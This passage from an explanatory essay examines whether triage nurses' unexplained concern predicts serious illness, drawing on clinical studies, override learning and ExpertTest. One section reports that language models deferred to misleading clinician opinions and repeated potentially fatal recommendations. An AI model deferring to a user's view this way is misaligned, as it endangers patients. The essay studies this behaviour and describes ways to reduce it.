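The result is the best evidence that nurses' concern contains useful information and that a hospital can act on it without asking for reasons. Rossetti, quoted in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, credits the system with "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". Perhaps doctors who would have discounted a nurse's remark took a red icon more seriously, which would be useful but a little discouraging for the nurses.

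Very little of the method carries over to the triage desk. The icon appears only after a patient has spent 24 hours in hospital, and its developers say its main advantage is that it can warn up to 42 hours earlier than other systems. The man with the stomach ache arrived two minutes ago and, like everyone else in the queue, has one set of vital signs, so there is no way to tell whether his nurse is checking him unusually often.

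A triage nurse's concern may leave a few traces. She might take a patient's blood pressure twice, type a longer note than usual or keep him at the desk for an extra minute. Each of these could also have an ordinary explanation, such as a badly fitting cuff or a talkative patient. Inferring concern from such traces looks more promising in the waiting room, where patients can spend hours and a nurse may keep going back to one of them. Rossetti and colleagues plan to extend CONCERN to emergency departments.

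A system that infers risk from nurses' attention can also underestimate the risk to patients they overlook. Nurses may check less often on a patient who doesn't speak their language just because talking to him takes longer, which would make him look safer to the system than he is. A field where nurses rate their concern would have the same problem only if they also felt less worried about him.

### Learning from overrides

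Hospitals already collect data on clinicians overriding software. A review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of drug alerts. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, propose using each override to train the tool, whereas most people treat such figures as a sign that the alerts are poor or that clinicians ignore them. When a clinician considers a recommendation and does something else, she shows which action she prefers for a patient in that condition. Developers already train language models on people's preferences between two answers, and the same mathematics could apply to overrides.

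The chance that a clinician prefers her own action to the tool's is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × d))

Here d is how much better her action really is for the patient, and β is higher for clinicians who are more skilled at that kind of decision. If her action is better by one unit and β is 0.5, she will prefer it 62% of the time, not much better than chance. If β is 3, she will prefer it 95% of the time. An override by a clinician with a β of 3 should therefore change the tool much more than one by a clinician with a β of 0.5.

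The reason for an override also matters. Singh and colleagues distinguish five kinds, each calling for a different response. Their examples come from the care of long-term illness, and the triage examples below are invented.

| Source of the override | Example at triage | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The patient's face is grey | The tool needs a new input |
| A different judgment of the same facts | The nurse distrusts a normal pulse in a man on beta blockers | The tool's recommendation |
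| Practical limits | The nurse agrees with level 2, but no bed is free | Nothing, and the developers discard the case |
| A local rule | The hospital moves up every chemotherapy patient with a fever | The tool needs to include the rule |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A new nurse moves up every child with a rash | The nurse needs support |

Mixing up clinicians' reasons for their decisions can do harm. Suppose 35 of 50 doctors reject a good heart drug because they have never prescribed it. A simple system would treat the rejections as evidence against the drug and stop recommending it, when the doctors needed help using it. Similarly, a triage tool could learn to assign certain patients to level 3, even though nurses had been putting them there only because the department was full.

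Clinicians don't label their overrides, so Singh and colleagues would infer the kind of override from patterns over time. That is much harder for an unexplained concern. The nurse who moves the man to level 2 may have private information, but she may also be inexperienced. None of the five kinds covers tiredness or prejudice. The proposal is also designed for clinicians who make hundreds of decisions a week about the same patients and can follow them for months, whereas a triage nurse makes one decision about a stranger. Singh and colleagues have not yet published tests of their predictions.

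Overrides also can't help a tool tell apart patients whose records look the same. If nurses moved up the right 5 of 100 patients with records like this man's, a tool trained on those overrides still couldn't identify the five. It could learn to use a sign such as a grey face only after someone had added a way to record it.

Records of unexplained overrides could, however, help researchers discover what the tool is missing. If the overrides at one hospital catch more sick patients than chance would, researchers could interview the nurses about those cases, as others did in neonatal intensive care, and add fields to the tool for any cues they find. Nurses could then record a reason for some of the concerns they previously couldn't explain.

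### When the tool repeats what clinicians already suspected

Agniel and colleagues (2018) and, in work on sepsis alerts, Kamran and colleagues (2024) warned that a model may reflect suspicions clinicians already had. A doctor who suspects a blood infection orders blood cultures, and the order enters the record at once. A model can learn that patients with such orders often have sepsis, and its predictions will look very accurate.

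Suppose doctors already suspect sepsis in 80 of 100 patients who have it, and have ordered cultures for them. The model flags all 80, plus 4 of the 20 whom nobody suspects. Its sensitivity looks good at 84%, but it finds only 20% of the patients for whom an alert could have given doctors new information.

This objection applies differently to a system meant to pass concern on. CONCERN is designed to repeat what nurses already suspect, and it seems to have helped because doctors and other colleagues could see the result. The person who was worried was often not the person who could order treatment, but at the triage desk they may be the same person. When the nurse enters a strong worry about the man with the stomach ache, the tool's estimate rises to 7% and it recommends level 2. She may feel that the software has confirmed her hunch, and a doctor who hears about both her worry and the tool's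 recommendation may count one opinion twice. The department could prevent this by showing both results, level 3 from the record alone and level 2 with the nurse's worry included.

The signal may also weaken once staff start to rely on it. CONCERN learned from nurses who decided for themselves whom to check. If nurses begin to wait for a red icon before making an extra visit, as automation bias would encourage, the visits that should turn it red won't happen. A red icon could also prompt more checks, which go into the record and keep the icon red for a patient who is getting better.

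Nurses could misuse ratings to get a patient seen quickly for reasons other than concern, just as they could misuse a rule that any stated concern must prevail. With ratings, the hospital can detect the misuse, because the likelihood ratio for a 3 will fall when the developers next calculate it. But the correction comes late, and it also lowers the weight of every honest 3. To keep the ratings meaningful, the hospital would have to keep comparing them with outcomes for as long as it uses the tool.

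### Language models that follow the clinician's lead

With a language model, a department wouldn't need a special field for concern. A nurse could type "I'm worried about him" at the end of her note, and the model would process it with everything else. But nobody has decided how much weight the sentence should get.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a clinician's opinion can change such models' answers. The Stanford-led team tested eight models on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran some models at several settings for how long the model reasons, making 21 versions in all. Each version first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's opinion attached and an instruction to still do its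 own analysis.

The experts' opinions strongly affected the models' answers. The models' lists of diagnoses shared at least three items with an expert's list in 65.8% of runs before they were given that list, and in 93.5% afterwards. For next steps, such as tests and treatments, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

With the expert's opinion, all 21 versions of the models improved, including the correct diagnosis more often by 20.4 percentage points on average. The expert's list always contained the correct answer, though, so a model could improve just by copying it. With a misleading opinion that left out the correct diagnosis, the models did worse by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 21 versions. The average loss is much smaller than the average gain, but comparing the two makes the models look more useful than they are, because the gain came when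 the clinician already had the right answer and the loss came when she needed help.

The models differed widely. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting lost nothing. The misleading opinions also included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest, and other clinicians had rated how much harm each step could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at the same setting repeated 11.1%. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so a hospital would have to test the one it planned to use.

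Lopez and colleagues found two ways to reduce the damage. One was to run the model 20 times on the same case and keep only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal advice from 32.1% to 5.3%. The other was to change the prompt, and telling the model explicitly that the clinician was unsure helped most. In the three models that the team tested this way, this change restored the accuracy lost to misleading opinions and kept the benefit of good ones.

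These were diagnostic puzzles with long written histories, and the clinicians' opinions named specific diseases. A triage nurse who says only that she is worried gives a model no diagnosis to copy and nothing to check against the record, so it might move up every patient with that sentence in the note, or ignore the sentence. A statistical model with a field for rating concern is more predictable, because developers set the rating's weight from patients' outcomes and can publish it. If a department does use a language model, the results on uncertainty suggest that the nurse should type both that the patient worries her and that she can't say why.

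## How well unexplained concern predicts serious illness

The earlier examples used an invented likelihood ratio of 4.4 for a nurse's unexplained concern. The real ratio would have to be at least about 4.1 to move the man with the stomach ache up to level 2. If a nurse's concern is much weaker evidence than that, supporters of the score are right to leave him at level 3.

Researchers have tried to measure the ratio, mostly with doctors and often with children, but they have asked different questions. Some asked clinicians whether something felt wrong despite reassuring findings. Others asked how ill the patient seemed overall, which a clinician can often judge from age or laboured breathing. A study of overall judgment can show that clinicians triage well without showing anything about concern they can't explain.

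### Children who did not seem seriously ill

The closest match to the nurse's worry comes from family medicine. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed visits by 3,890 children in Flanders, Belgium, who saw a general practitioner or community paediatrician within five days of falling ill. At the end of each visit, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the history, observation and examination. The doctor separately recorded any gut feeling, defined as "an intuitive feeling that something was wrong even if the clinician was unsure ...". By then the doctors had examined the child and knew about signs such as fever and fast breathing, but they had no test results.

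A panel later decided, without knowing what the doctors had recorded, which children had spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection, such as pneumonia or meningitis. Six of the 3,369 children the doctors had judged not seriously ill turned out to have a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
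| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

Sensitivity was therefore 2 out of 6, or 33%. Doctors also had a gut feeling about 44 of the 3,363 children without a serious infection, or 1.31%. The likelihood ratio is

33.3% ÷ 1.31% ≈ 25.5

This is very strong evidence, far stronger than the invented figure of 4.4. But serious infection was so rare among these children that only 2 of the 46 who prompted a gut feeling (about 4%) had it.

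Acting on every gut feeling would have meant 44 false alarms for two catches, or 22 for each. So it pays to act if missing a serious infection is at least 22 times as bad as raising a false alarm. (The closeness to the 22.5 calculated earlier for the man with the stomach ache is a coincidence.)

Whether 22 false alarms are too many depends on what clinicians do in response. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for. They don't suggest sending all these children to hospital. Taking a second look at 22 children to find one with pneumonia seems worthwhile, but moving 22 people up a crowded queue would be a greater burden because other patients would wait longer.

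The ratio depends on only two children, though. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 7.9 to 82. If the doctor had felt no concern about one of those two, the ratio would have been about 13, with 44 false alarms and one correct alarm.

Referral could also have inflated the figure. Doctors sent children to hospital more often when they had a gut feeling, and hospital tests may have found infections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Van den Bruel and colleagues reply that the ratio was similar for children who seemed mildly ill and so were not referred at first (25.5) and for all the children (22.4).

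Gut feeling also missed four of the six infections, so its absence is not very reassuring. It works better combined with other signs. In an editorial, Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that flags a child if any of four things is present: a clinician's gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, or diarrhoea in a child aged 12 to 30 months. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%, so it misses very few sick children but flags 13% of the others. That is about ten times the share that gut feeling alone flagged among the children who seemed mildly ill.

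### Where the Belgian doctors' feeling came from

By far the strongest predictor of a doctor's gut feeling was the parents' belief that this illness was different from earlier ones, which multiplied the odds by 36. Doctors were also more likely to have a gut feeling if the child did not laugh or was breathing fast. But all the recorded features together explained only about a third of the variation in gut feeling. The rest could be due to information only the doctor had, or to differences between doctors unrelated to the child.

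A doctor's odds of reporting a gut feeling fell by about 5% with each extra year since graduation, and senior doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than junior doctors'. Benner's stages of skill would predict a different effect of experience. Van den Bruel and colleagues think doctors gradually learn to recognise what once only made them uneasy, and then count it as part of the ordinary assessment.

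Doctors did not always act on a gut feeling. They did not send nine of the 21 children in the whole study who had a serious infection to hospital after the first visit, although they had a gut feeling about four of the nine. One was a five-year-old who was drowsy and did not laugh but had a normal temperature of 36.9°C. The doctor suspected a viral stomach infection and a cold, but the child was later admitted to hospital with a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels. A systematic review by Carter, Roland and colleagues (2020) lists clinicians' use or neglect of gut feeling among the factors that influence when children are admitted to hospital.

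### Children with coughs in England

A larger study seems to contradict the Belgian one. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,377 children in England who had a cough and a respiratory infection and saw a general practitioner or nurse practitioner. After examining each child, the clinician answered yes or no to the statement "my gut feeling is 'something is wrong'".

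Clinicians reported a gut feeling about 1,706 children, about one in five. Within 30 days, 30 of these children were admitted to hospital with a respiratory infection, as were 48 of the other 6,671. The sensitivity was therefore 38%, slightly better than in Belgium. But clinicians also had a gut feeling about 20% of the children who were not admitted, so the likelihood ratio was only 1.9, with 56 false alarms for each admission they correctly flagged. When Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for wheezing, age and other recorded facts, this weak link disappeared.

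Much of the difference probably comes from what the clinicians meant by a gut feeling. The instructions described it as a sense that the illness might be more serious than it appeared, but many clinicians seem to have ticked the box for any child who was plainly ill. More than half of the children who prompted a gut feeling had crackles in the chest, which a clinician can name as a reason for concern, compared with a tenth of the others. Turnbull and colleagues accept that their clinicians probably used a broad definition, and suspect that some used gut feeling as a proxy for signs they had already found.

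The researchers also tried to reproduce the Belgian definition by picking out 242 children whose clinician had a gut feeling but rated the illness no higher than 2 out of 10 for severity. The odds of admission were 1.26 times as high for these children (confidence interval 0.38 to 4.13). This counts against the Belgian result, because even the top of the interval is well below 7.9.

However, the English study only partly repeats the Belgian one. Turnbull and colleagues seem to have compared the 242 children with all the others, including those who looked very ill, while the Belgian study compared only children who seemed well. The outcomes also differed. Over half of the Belgian children with a serious infection had pneumonia, while most of the English admissions were for illnesses such as bronchiolitis, viral wheeze and croup. Every child in the English study also had a cough, which made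 doctors in the Belgian study less likely to have a gut feeling.

Some correct hunches could also have looked wrong because treatment kept the child out of hospital. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who worried them and 26% of the rest, though Turnbull and colleagues cite evidence that antibiotics do little to prevent admission in such cases.

The Belgian doctors reported the feeling for only about one in 73 of the children who seemed mildly ill, while the English clinicians reported it freely. A hospital that gives its nurses a box marked "worried" should probably expect a ratio closer to the English one unless it explains very clearly when to tick it.

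### Doctors and parents in a children's emergency department

Family doctors often know a child already, but emergency staff rarely do. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 children with fever at a hospital in Riga, Latvia. Doctors recorded any gut feeling of serious illness after examining the child but before seeing test results. Forty-six of the children had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had recorded a gut feeling for 23 of these 46 and for 19 of the other 116, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.1.

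Gut feeling was informative in the study by Urbane and colleagues, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.1, though much less so than in Belgium. Their conclusion that it was not significantly predictive is therefore oddly worded.

Of the 23 infected children whom the doctors had worried about, 21 also had at least one recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness, shortness of breath or a rash that does not fade under pressure. Only two had no such sign, so the study provides very little evidence about how often emergency doctors are right when they can't explain their concern.

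The sample was also unusual because the team enrolled only about a tenth of eligible children on recruitment days, and children waiting for blood results were easier to recruit than those who went home quickly.

The same doctors could also record feeling reassured, which was more informative than their worry. They felt reassured about 46 children, two of whom had a serious infection. The odds of serious infection fell to roughly a ninth when a doctor felt reassured. A rule that lets gut feeling raise a patient's priority but never lower it would not use this information, which may be justified given the two infections that would have been missed.

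Parents' concern predicted serious infection much less well in the emergency department than in family medicine. *Patients’ gut feelings seem useful in primary care professionals’ decision making* gives a likelihood ratio of 14.4 in family medicine for parents' sense that an illness was different from earlier ones. In the Riga emergency department study, the ratio was 1.4, probably because parents don't usually take a child to hospital for an illness that seems familiar. Nearly two thirds of the parents in that study said the illness was different, so their answer did little to distinguish children with serious infections from the rest.

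There is little evidence on parents' concern. The review *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* found only one study with original figures on its accuracy, and that study was based on the Belgian children. But a parent's concern is easier to collect than a nurse's unexplained concern, because a department can ask about it with a single question.

### First impressions of adults

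The studies of adults in emergency departments mostly measure overall judgment. For *Short-term mortality in older medical emergency patients can be predicted* (2019), Zelis, Mauritz and colleagues asked nurses and doctors at two Dutch hospitals to rate their concern about 602 patients aged 65 or over on a scale from 1 to 5. The staff gave their ratings soon after each patient arrived, before taking a history or doing an examination, so they had probably not seen any vital signs. Within 30 days, 66 of the patients had died.

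Nurses' and doctors' concern predicted these deaths equally well, with an AUC of 0.75 for both, compared with 0.64 for the patients' own concern. The nurses had a median of only three years' experience and the doctors two, so clinicians don't seem to need decades of experience to form a fairly useful first impression. However, staff were not asked whether they had a reason for their concern, so a nurse could have given a high score because the patient was 92 and struggling to breathe.

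The most interesting figures are about disagreement. Zelis and colleagues counted a nurse as concerned at a score of 3 or more and a doctor at 4 or more.

| Who was concerned | Patients | Died within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 94 | 36.2% |
| Nurse only | 188 | 11.2% |
| Doctor only | 26 | 3.8% |
| Neither | 256 | 3.1% |

The likelihood ratio when only the nurse was concerned was 1.0, meaning that these patients died about as often as the average patient in the study. But they died more than three times as often as patients who worried neither the nurse nor the doctor, so a doctor who is not worried about a patient still learns something from the nurse's concern. Part of this may come from the cut-offs, since a nurse and a doctor who both answered 3 would count as disagreeing.

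*Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality* tested an even quicker impression at a Danish hospital. Trained nurses triaged patients with a standard system, and staff who take blood samples sorted them into the same four colours based only on a look at the patient and the main complaint, with no vital signs. Across some 6,300 visits, the blood-sampling staff's sorting had an AUC of 0.73 for death within 30 days, compared with 0.62 for formal triage. The two methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.05).

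This result is embarrassing for formal triage, but it is unclear how much it shows about intuition. People can see at a glance that a patient is old and frail, and such patients are more likely to die within a month, whether or not they need a doctor in the next ten minutes. Age is already in the record, so an AI tool would use it too. The hospital also treated patients according to the nurses' triage level, and fast treatment may have saved some patients the nurses had marked as urgent. In *Triage*, an editorial on the full study, Weber (2019) adds that the study took place at one hospital and never checked whether two blood-takers would agree about the same patient.

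Weber also cites a 2011 comparison in which 8.3% of patients were undertriaged when nurses sorted them informally, against 13.5% under the ESI and 11.2% under the Manchester system. *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* studied older patients with vague complaints and found that adding a doctor's first impression improved the prediction of death. It proposes that a score of 9 or 10 for "looking ill" could be enough on its own to move a patient to level 2, but this rule still needs testing on new patients.

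The most recent study, *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026), is also by far the largest. It compared nurses' triage categories with five scores calculated from vital signs, using 361,927 adult visits to a hospital in Rome. About 1.2% of the patients died or went to intensive care within 24 hours. The nurses' categories predicted these outcomes with an AUC of 0.872, practically the same as the best score (0.875) and better than the other four.

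The nurses put 4% of patients in the top category. This group included 59.5% of those who died or went to intensive care, and 3.5% of everyone else. The National Early Warning Score, at a cut-off that flagged a similar share of everyone else, picked out only 36% of those who died or went to intensive care. The nurses' label may have helped some patients get an intensive care bed, which would make the nurses' predictions look more accurate than they were.

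The nurses in Rome could see the vital signs and followed a regional system that names particular emergencies, so their category was an overall judgment with many stated reasons behind it. The study is good evidence against replacing nurses with a simple score. But 417 of the patients whom nurses classed as non-urgent died or went to intensive care, and the data don't show whether any nurse had felt uneasy about them.

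### Why a weaker signal can cause fewer false alarms

The table gives each study's likelihood ratio and the number of false alarms for each serious illness caught, which also depends on how common serious illness is. Some figures are calculated from the published counts. For Bonadia and colleagues, the top triage category counts as the alarm.

| Study | Vital signs seen? | Kind of judgment | Likelihood ratio | False alarms per catch |
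|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues | Yes | Concern despite a mild clinical impression | 25.5 | 22 |
| Turnbull and colleagues | Yes | Concern, often with clear signs | 1.9 | 56 |
| Urbane and colleagues | Yes | Concern, often with clear signs | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Zelis and colleagues, nurses | Probably not | Overall first impression | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Zelis and colleagues, doctors | Probably not | Overall first impression | 3.2 | 2.5 |
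| Bonadia and colleagues | Yes | Overall triage judgment | 17 | 5 |

A gut feeling was much weaker evidence of serious infection in Riga than in Flanders, yet it produced less than one false alarm for each serious infection detected, because more than a quarter of the children in Riga had one. A department therefore can't assume that the Belgian figure of 22 false alarms per detected infection applies to its own patients. It has to know how common serious illness is among them. The benefit of detecting an illness also varies. Spotting a child's pneumonia early may save her life, while some of the older Dutch patients would have died within a month however quickly a doctor saw them.

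The Belgian ratio would raise the risk for the man with the stomach ache from 1% to about 20%, well into level 2. The Dutch nurses' ratio of 1.9 would raise it to 1.9% and leave him at level 3. Neither calculation is really sound. The Belgian doctors had examined children, and he is an adult whom a nurse has seen for two minutes. The Dutch nurses' concern partly reflected age, which the 1% estimate already takes into account.

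The dispute is about a triage nurse's unexplained concern for an adult with a low score, which none of these studies measured. A reasonable guess is that the ratio is above 1 and well below 25, and higher where nurses voice such concerns sparingly. That range includes the 4.1 he would need, so the existing evidence can't settle his case.

### What would settle the point

In a decisive study, triage nurses would record for every patient whether they were worried and whether they could give a reason. They would do this after entering the vital signs but before seeing the tool's recommendation. The study would need every patient because the likelihood ratio depends as much on the well patients who didn't worry the nurse as on the sick ones who did. The researchers would then calculate separate likelihood ratios for concerns with and without a reason among patients with low scores.

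The study would have to be large. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients (1%) are critically ill, and nurses worry without a stated reason about 35% of those and 8% of the others, as in the earlier invented figures. The ratio would be 4.4, with a confidence interval from about 3.3 to 5.8, far narrower than the Belgian interval. But if the low-score patients resembled the non-urgent group in Rome, where only 0.17% died or went to intensive care within a day, the study would need nearly 60,000 of them to include 100 who did.

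Choosing which outcome to measure would be harder than finding the patients, because labelling a patient urgent can itself lead to admission, and fast treatment can prevent a collapse. Researchers could limit both problems by counting lifesaving treatments and confirmed diagnoses as well as deaths, and by having a panel judge each case without knowing what the nurse had recorded.

A department could fairly require nurses to give reasons for their concerns if unexplained concerns had a ratio near 1 and explained ones had a much higher ratio. If the two ratios were similar, that requirement would mean ignoring some patients the nurse was right to worry about.

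## Whether clinicians know something the record does not contain

Nobody has measured how much a triage nurse's unexplained concern should raise the estimated risk for an adult with a low score. Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether clinicians' decisions contain any information about patients that a tool could not get from the record. If they do, adding the nurse's judgment would improve the predictions of even the best possible tool trained on that record. Otherwise, a department with a good tool loses nothing by ignoring a nurse who disagrees with it.

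### How a worse predictor can still have something to add

The obvious way to find out is a contest between clinicians and a model, like those in the tradition of Paul Meehl. But the loser may still have information that the winner lacks, as Alur and colleagues illustrate with a simple model:

Y = X + U + noise

In medical terms, Y could be how ill a patient turns out to be, X what the record shows, and U something only the clinician can see, such as a grey face. The noise represents luck, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. X is equally likely to fall anywhere from −2 to 2, and U anywhere from −1 to 1, so what the record shows affects the outcome more than what only the clinician can see.

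The tool has only the record (X), but uses it perfectly and predicts that Y will equal X. A doctor sees both the record and the patient's face (U) but uses them crudely, scoring each as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, then adding the scores. Her predictions also vary randomly, by as much as luck does.

The tool's average squared error is 1.33, of which 0.33 comes from missing U and 1 from luck. The doctor's is 2.67, twice as large, with 0.33 each from her crude use of the record and of the face, and 1 each from luck and her own inconsistency. Even the best possible rescaling of her predictions would only reduce her error to 1.92, which is higher than the tool's.

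Suppose a colleague is just as crude and inconsistent but never looks at the patient's face. His error is also 2.67, because with these numbers ignoring U produces exactly as much error as using it crudely. He is as accurate as she is, but only her predictions can improve the tool. If the tool takes her prediction, subtracts the part she got from the record, and adds a quarter of what remains to its own prediction, its error falls from 1.33 to about 1.21.

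In their heart attack study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors often tested the wrong patients but also had electrocardiograms that the model lacked.

### Swapping decisions between matching patients

To tell the doctor from her colleague, Alur and colleagues start by assuming that the clinician adds nothing to the record, then check whether the data contradict this. Their null hypothesis is

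Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Ŷ is the clinician's prediction or decision, and the symbols mean that Y and Ŷ are independent once X is known. In other words, among patients with identical records, the clinician's decision has no connection with what happens to them. Suppose two men have the same record as the man with the stomach ache, and the nurse moves one of them up to level 2. Under the null hypothesis, he is no more likely to collapse than the one she left at level 3.

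Their test, called ExpertTest, works as follows:

1. Pair up patients whose records are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors in the clinicians' real decisions about these patients.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it comes up heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the one meant for the other. Leave the records and outcomes alone, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, each time starting from the real decisions.
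5. Calculate how often the swapped decisions had fewer errors than the real ones, counting a tie as half.

If clinicians can't tell the paired patients apart, the swapped decisions should do as well as the real ones about half the time. If the swapped decisions nearly always do worse, the clinicians were distinguishing between patients whose records look the same. The share calculated in the last step is a p-value. A low p-value means clinicians without private information would rarely have done so well by chance.

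The test doesn't require a theory of how clinicians think or a particular algorithm to compare them with. Any algorithm that uses only the record must make the same prediction for two patients whose records are identical. If clinicians can tell those patients apart, they can add information to any such algorithm, however sophisticated it is.

### Physicians and patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients with acute bleeding from the stomach or bowel, who came to three hospitals in an academic health system between 2014 and 2018. An emergency physician had to decide whether to admit each one. The standard tool for this decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine inputs: two blood tests (urea nitrogen and haemoglobin), systolic blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease, black stools or a recent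 faint. The score runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines allow patients who score 0 or 1 to go home.

The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes. The table compares the physicians with simple rules that admit everyone above a given score.

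| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen by physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone who scores above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Everyone who scores above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone who scores above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule is right 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the physicians, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed hospital care. Physicians admitted most patients because missing a bleed is much worse than admitting someone unnecessarily. Equally cautious rules perform about as well as the physicians did. The physicians therefore did better than their accuracy suggests, though nothing in these figures indicates that they knew anything the score left out.

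ExpertTest does give a sign that physicians know something the record doesn't contain. Its smallest run used 100 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs. In 94 of the pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions about the two patients doesn't change the number of errors, because either the decisions or the outcomes were the same. In five of the other six, the physicians had admitted the patient who needed it and discharged the one who didn't, so a swap adds errors. In the remaining pair they had done the opposite, so a swap removes errors.

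Six coin tosses can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 equally likely ways:

- **Fewer errors than the real decisions:** the sixth pair swaps and none of the other five does. This can happen in 1 way.
- **The same number of errors:** either no pair swaps (1 way), or the sixth pair swaps along with exactly one of the other five (5 ways). These 6 ties count as 3.
- **More errors:** the remaining 57 ways.

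The p-value is therefore (1 + 3) ÷ 64 = 0.0625. Alur and colleagues report 0.061 because their software ran 1,000 rounds of random swaps instead of counting every possibility.

That is slightly above 0.05, the usual cut-off, so 100 pairs are not quite enough. With 250 pairs, 12 swaps would have added errors and one would have removed them, and the p-value fell to 0.003. With 1,000 pairs, all still identical on the nine inputs, 42 swaps would have added errors and 2 would have removed them, and the p-value was below 0.001. When physicians admitted one patient from a pair and only one of the two needed it, they chose the right one 42 times out of 44. This result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed bleed is than an unnecessary admission, because each of these swaps adds one of each or removes one of each.

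### What the physicians may have known

The test shows only that the physicians used something outside the nine inputs. Those inputs don't include age or whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse. A physician who admits an 85-year-old on blood thinners and sends home a 30-year-old with the same score will do well on the test. She could easily give her reasons, and a better tool could use both facts.

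So the bleeding study doesn't show that unexplained concern is valuable. The physicians had also examined their patients and could see blood results, while a triage nurse has a couple of minutes and a set of vital signs.

Another difficulty is that the physicians' decisions may have affected the outcomes used to judge them. Alur and colleagues assume they did not. But a specialist may treat an admitted patient for a bleed that would have stopped at home, which makes the admission look right. If a discharged patient's bleeding returns and the patient goes to a hospital outside the system, the discharge looks right too. Alur and colleagues reply that specialists, not emergency physicians, usually decided on treatment, and that their hospitals dominate the region.

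A rough calculation suggests that missing return visits alone can't explain the result. Suppose the physicians had no private information, and 30% of the admitted patients in the matched pairs had a bad outcome. To get 42 pairs against 2, only about 2% of the discharged patients could have had a recorded bad outcome, so the hospitals would have had to miss more than nine in ten of the bad outcomes that occurred after discharge. Unnecessary treatment after admission is harder to rule out as an explanation.

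Finding that clinicians have private information also doesn't show that patients do better when a department acts on it. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) discusses a simple setting in which people choose whatever seems best given what they know. In that setting, the data can't show whether following an adviser instead would have produced better results, because nobody sees the outcome of the option not taken.

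The test can also underestimate what clinicians know. It uses their decisions as a stand-in for their information, an approach that *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends when researchers don't know what private information people have. But the test misses information that doesn't change a decision. These physicians admitted 86% of their patients, and they were surely more worried about some of them than others, but the decision to admit doesn't show which ones.

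### Why triage would be harder to test

A triage tool uses far more than nine inputs, so few patients have identical records. Pairing patients who are merely similar can produce a false result, because a clinician may be responding to a small recorded difference between them. Alur and colleagues showed this by simulating 500 patients, with three inputs each, and an expert who had no private information. When they paired up everyone, including patients who were not very similar, the test wrongly found private information every time.

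Serious illness is also much rarer among patients at triage than among patients who are bleeding. In 10,000 pairs of patients whose records all match that of the man with the stomach ache, each with a 1% risk of critical illness, only about 198 pairs would contain one critically ill patient and one who is not. Under the earlier invented figures, in which nurses worry about 35% of the critically ill and 8% of the others, the nurse would worry about only the ill patient in about 64 of those pairs and only the other patient in about 10. The remaining pairs would provide no evidence either way, so this study would find fewer than one useful pair per 100, compared with six in the first 100 pairs of the bleeding study.

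### Groups that no simple model can separate

When the same team grouped 2,893 of the bleeding patients by identical values on just nine inputs, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. The full sample is large enough to show that physicians add something on average, but the groups are too small to show where they add it.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore use a looser standard. Instead of requiring patients to have identical records, they group patients whom no model of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. Formally, a group is indistinguishable if, for every model f of that type,

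|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

Here f(X) is the model's prediction, α is a small tolerance, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If the covariance is close to zero, patients with a higher predicted risk are hardly more likely than the rest of the group to have a bad outcome.

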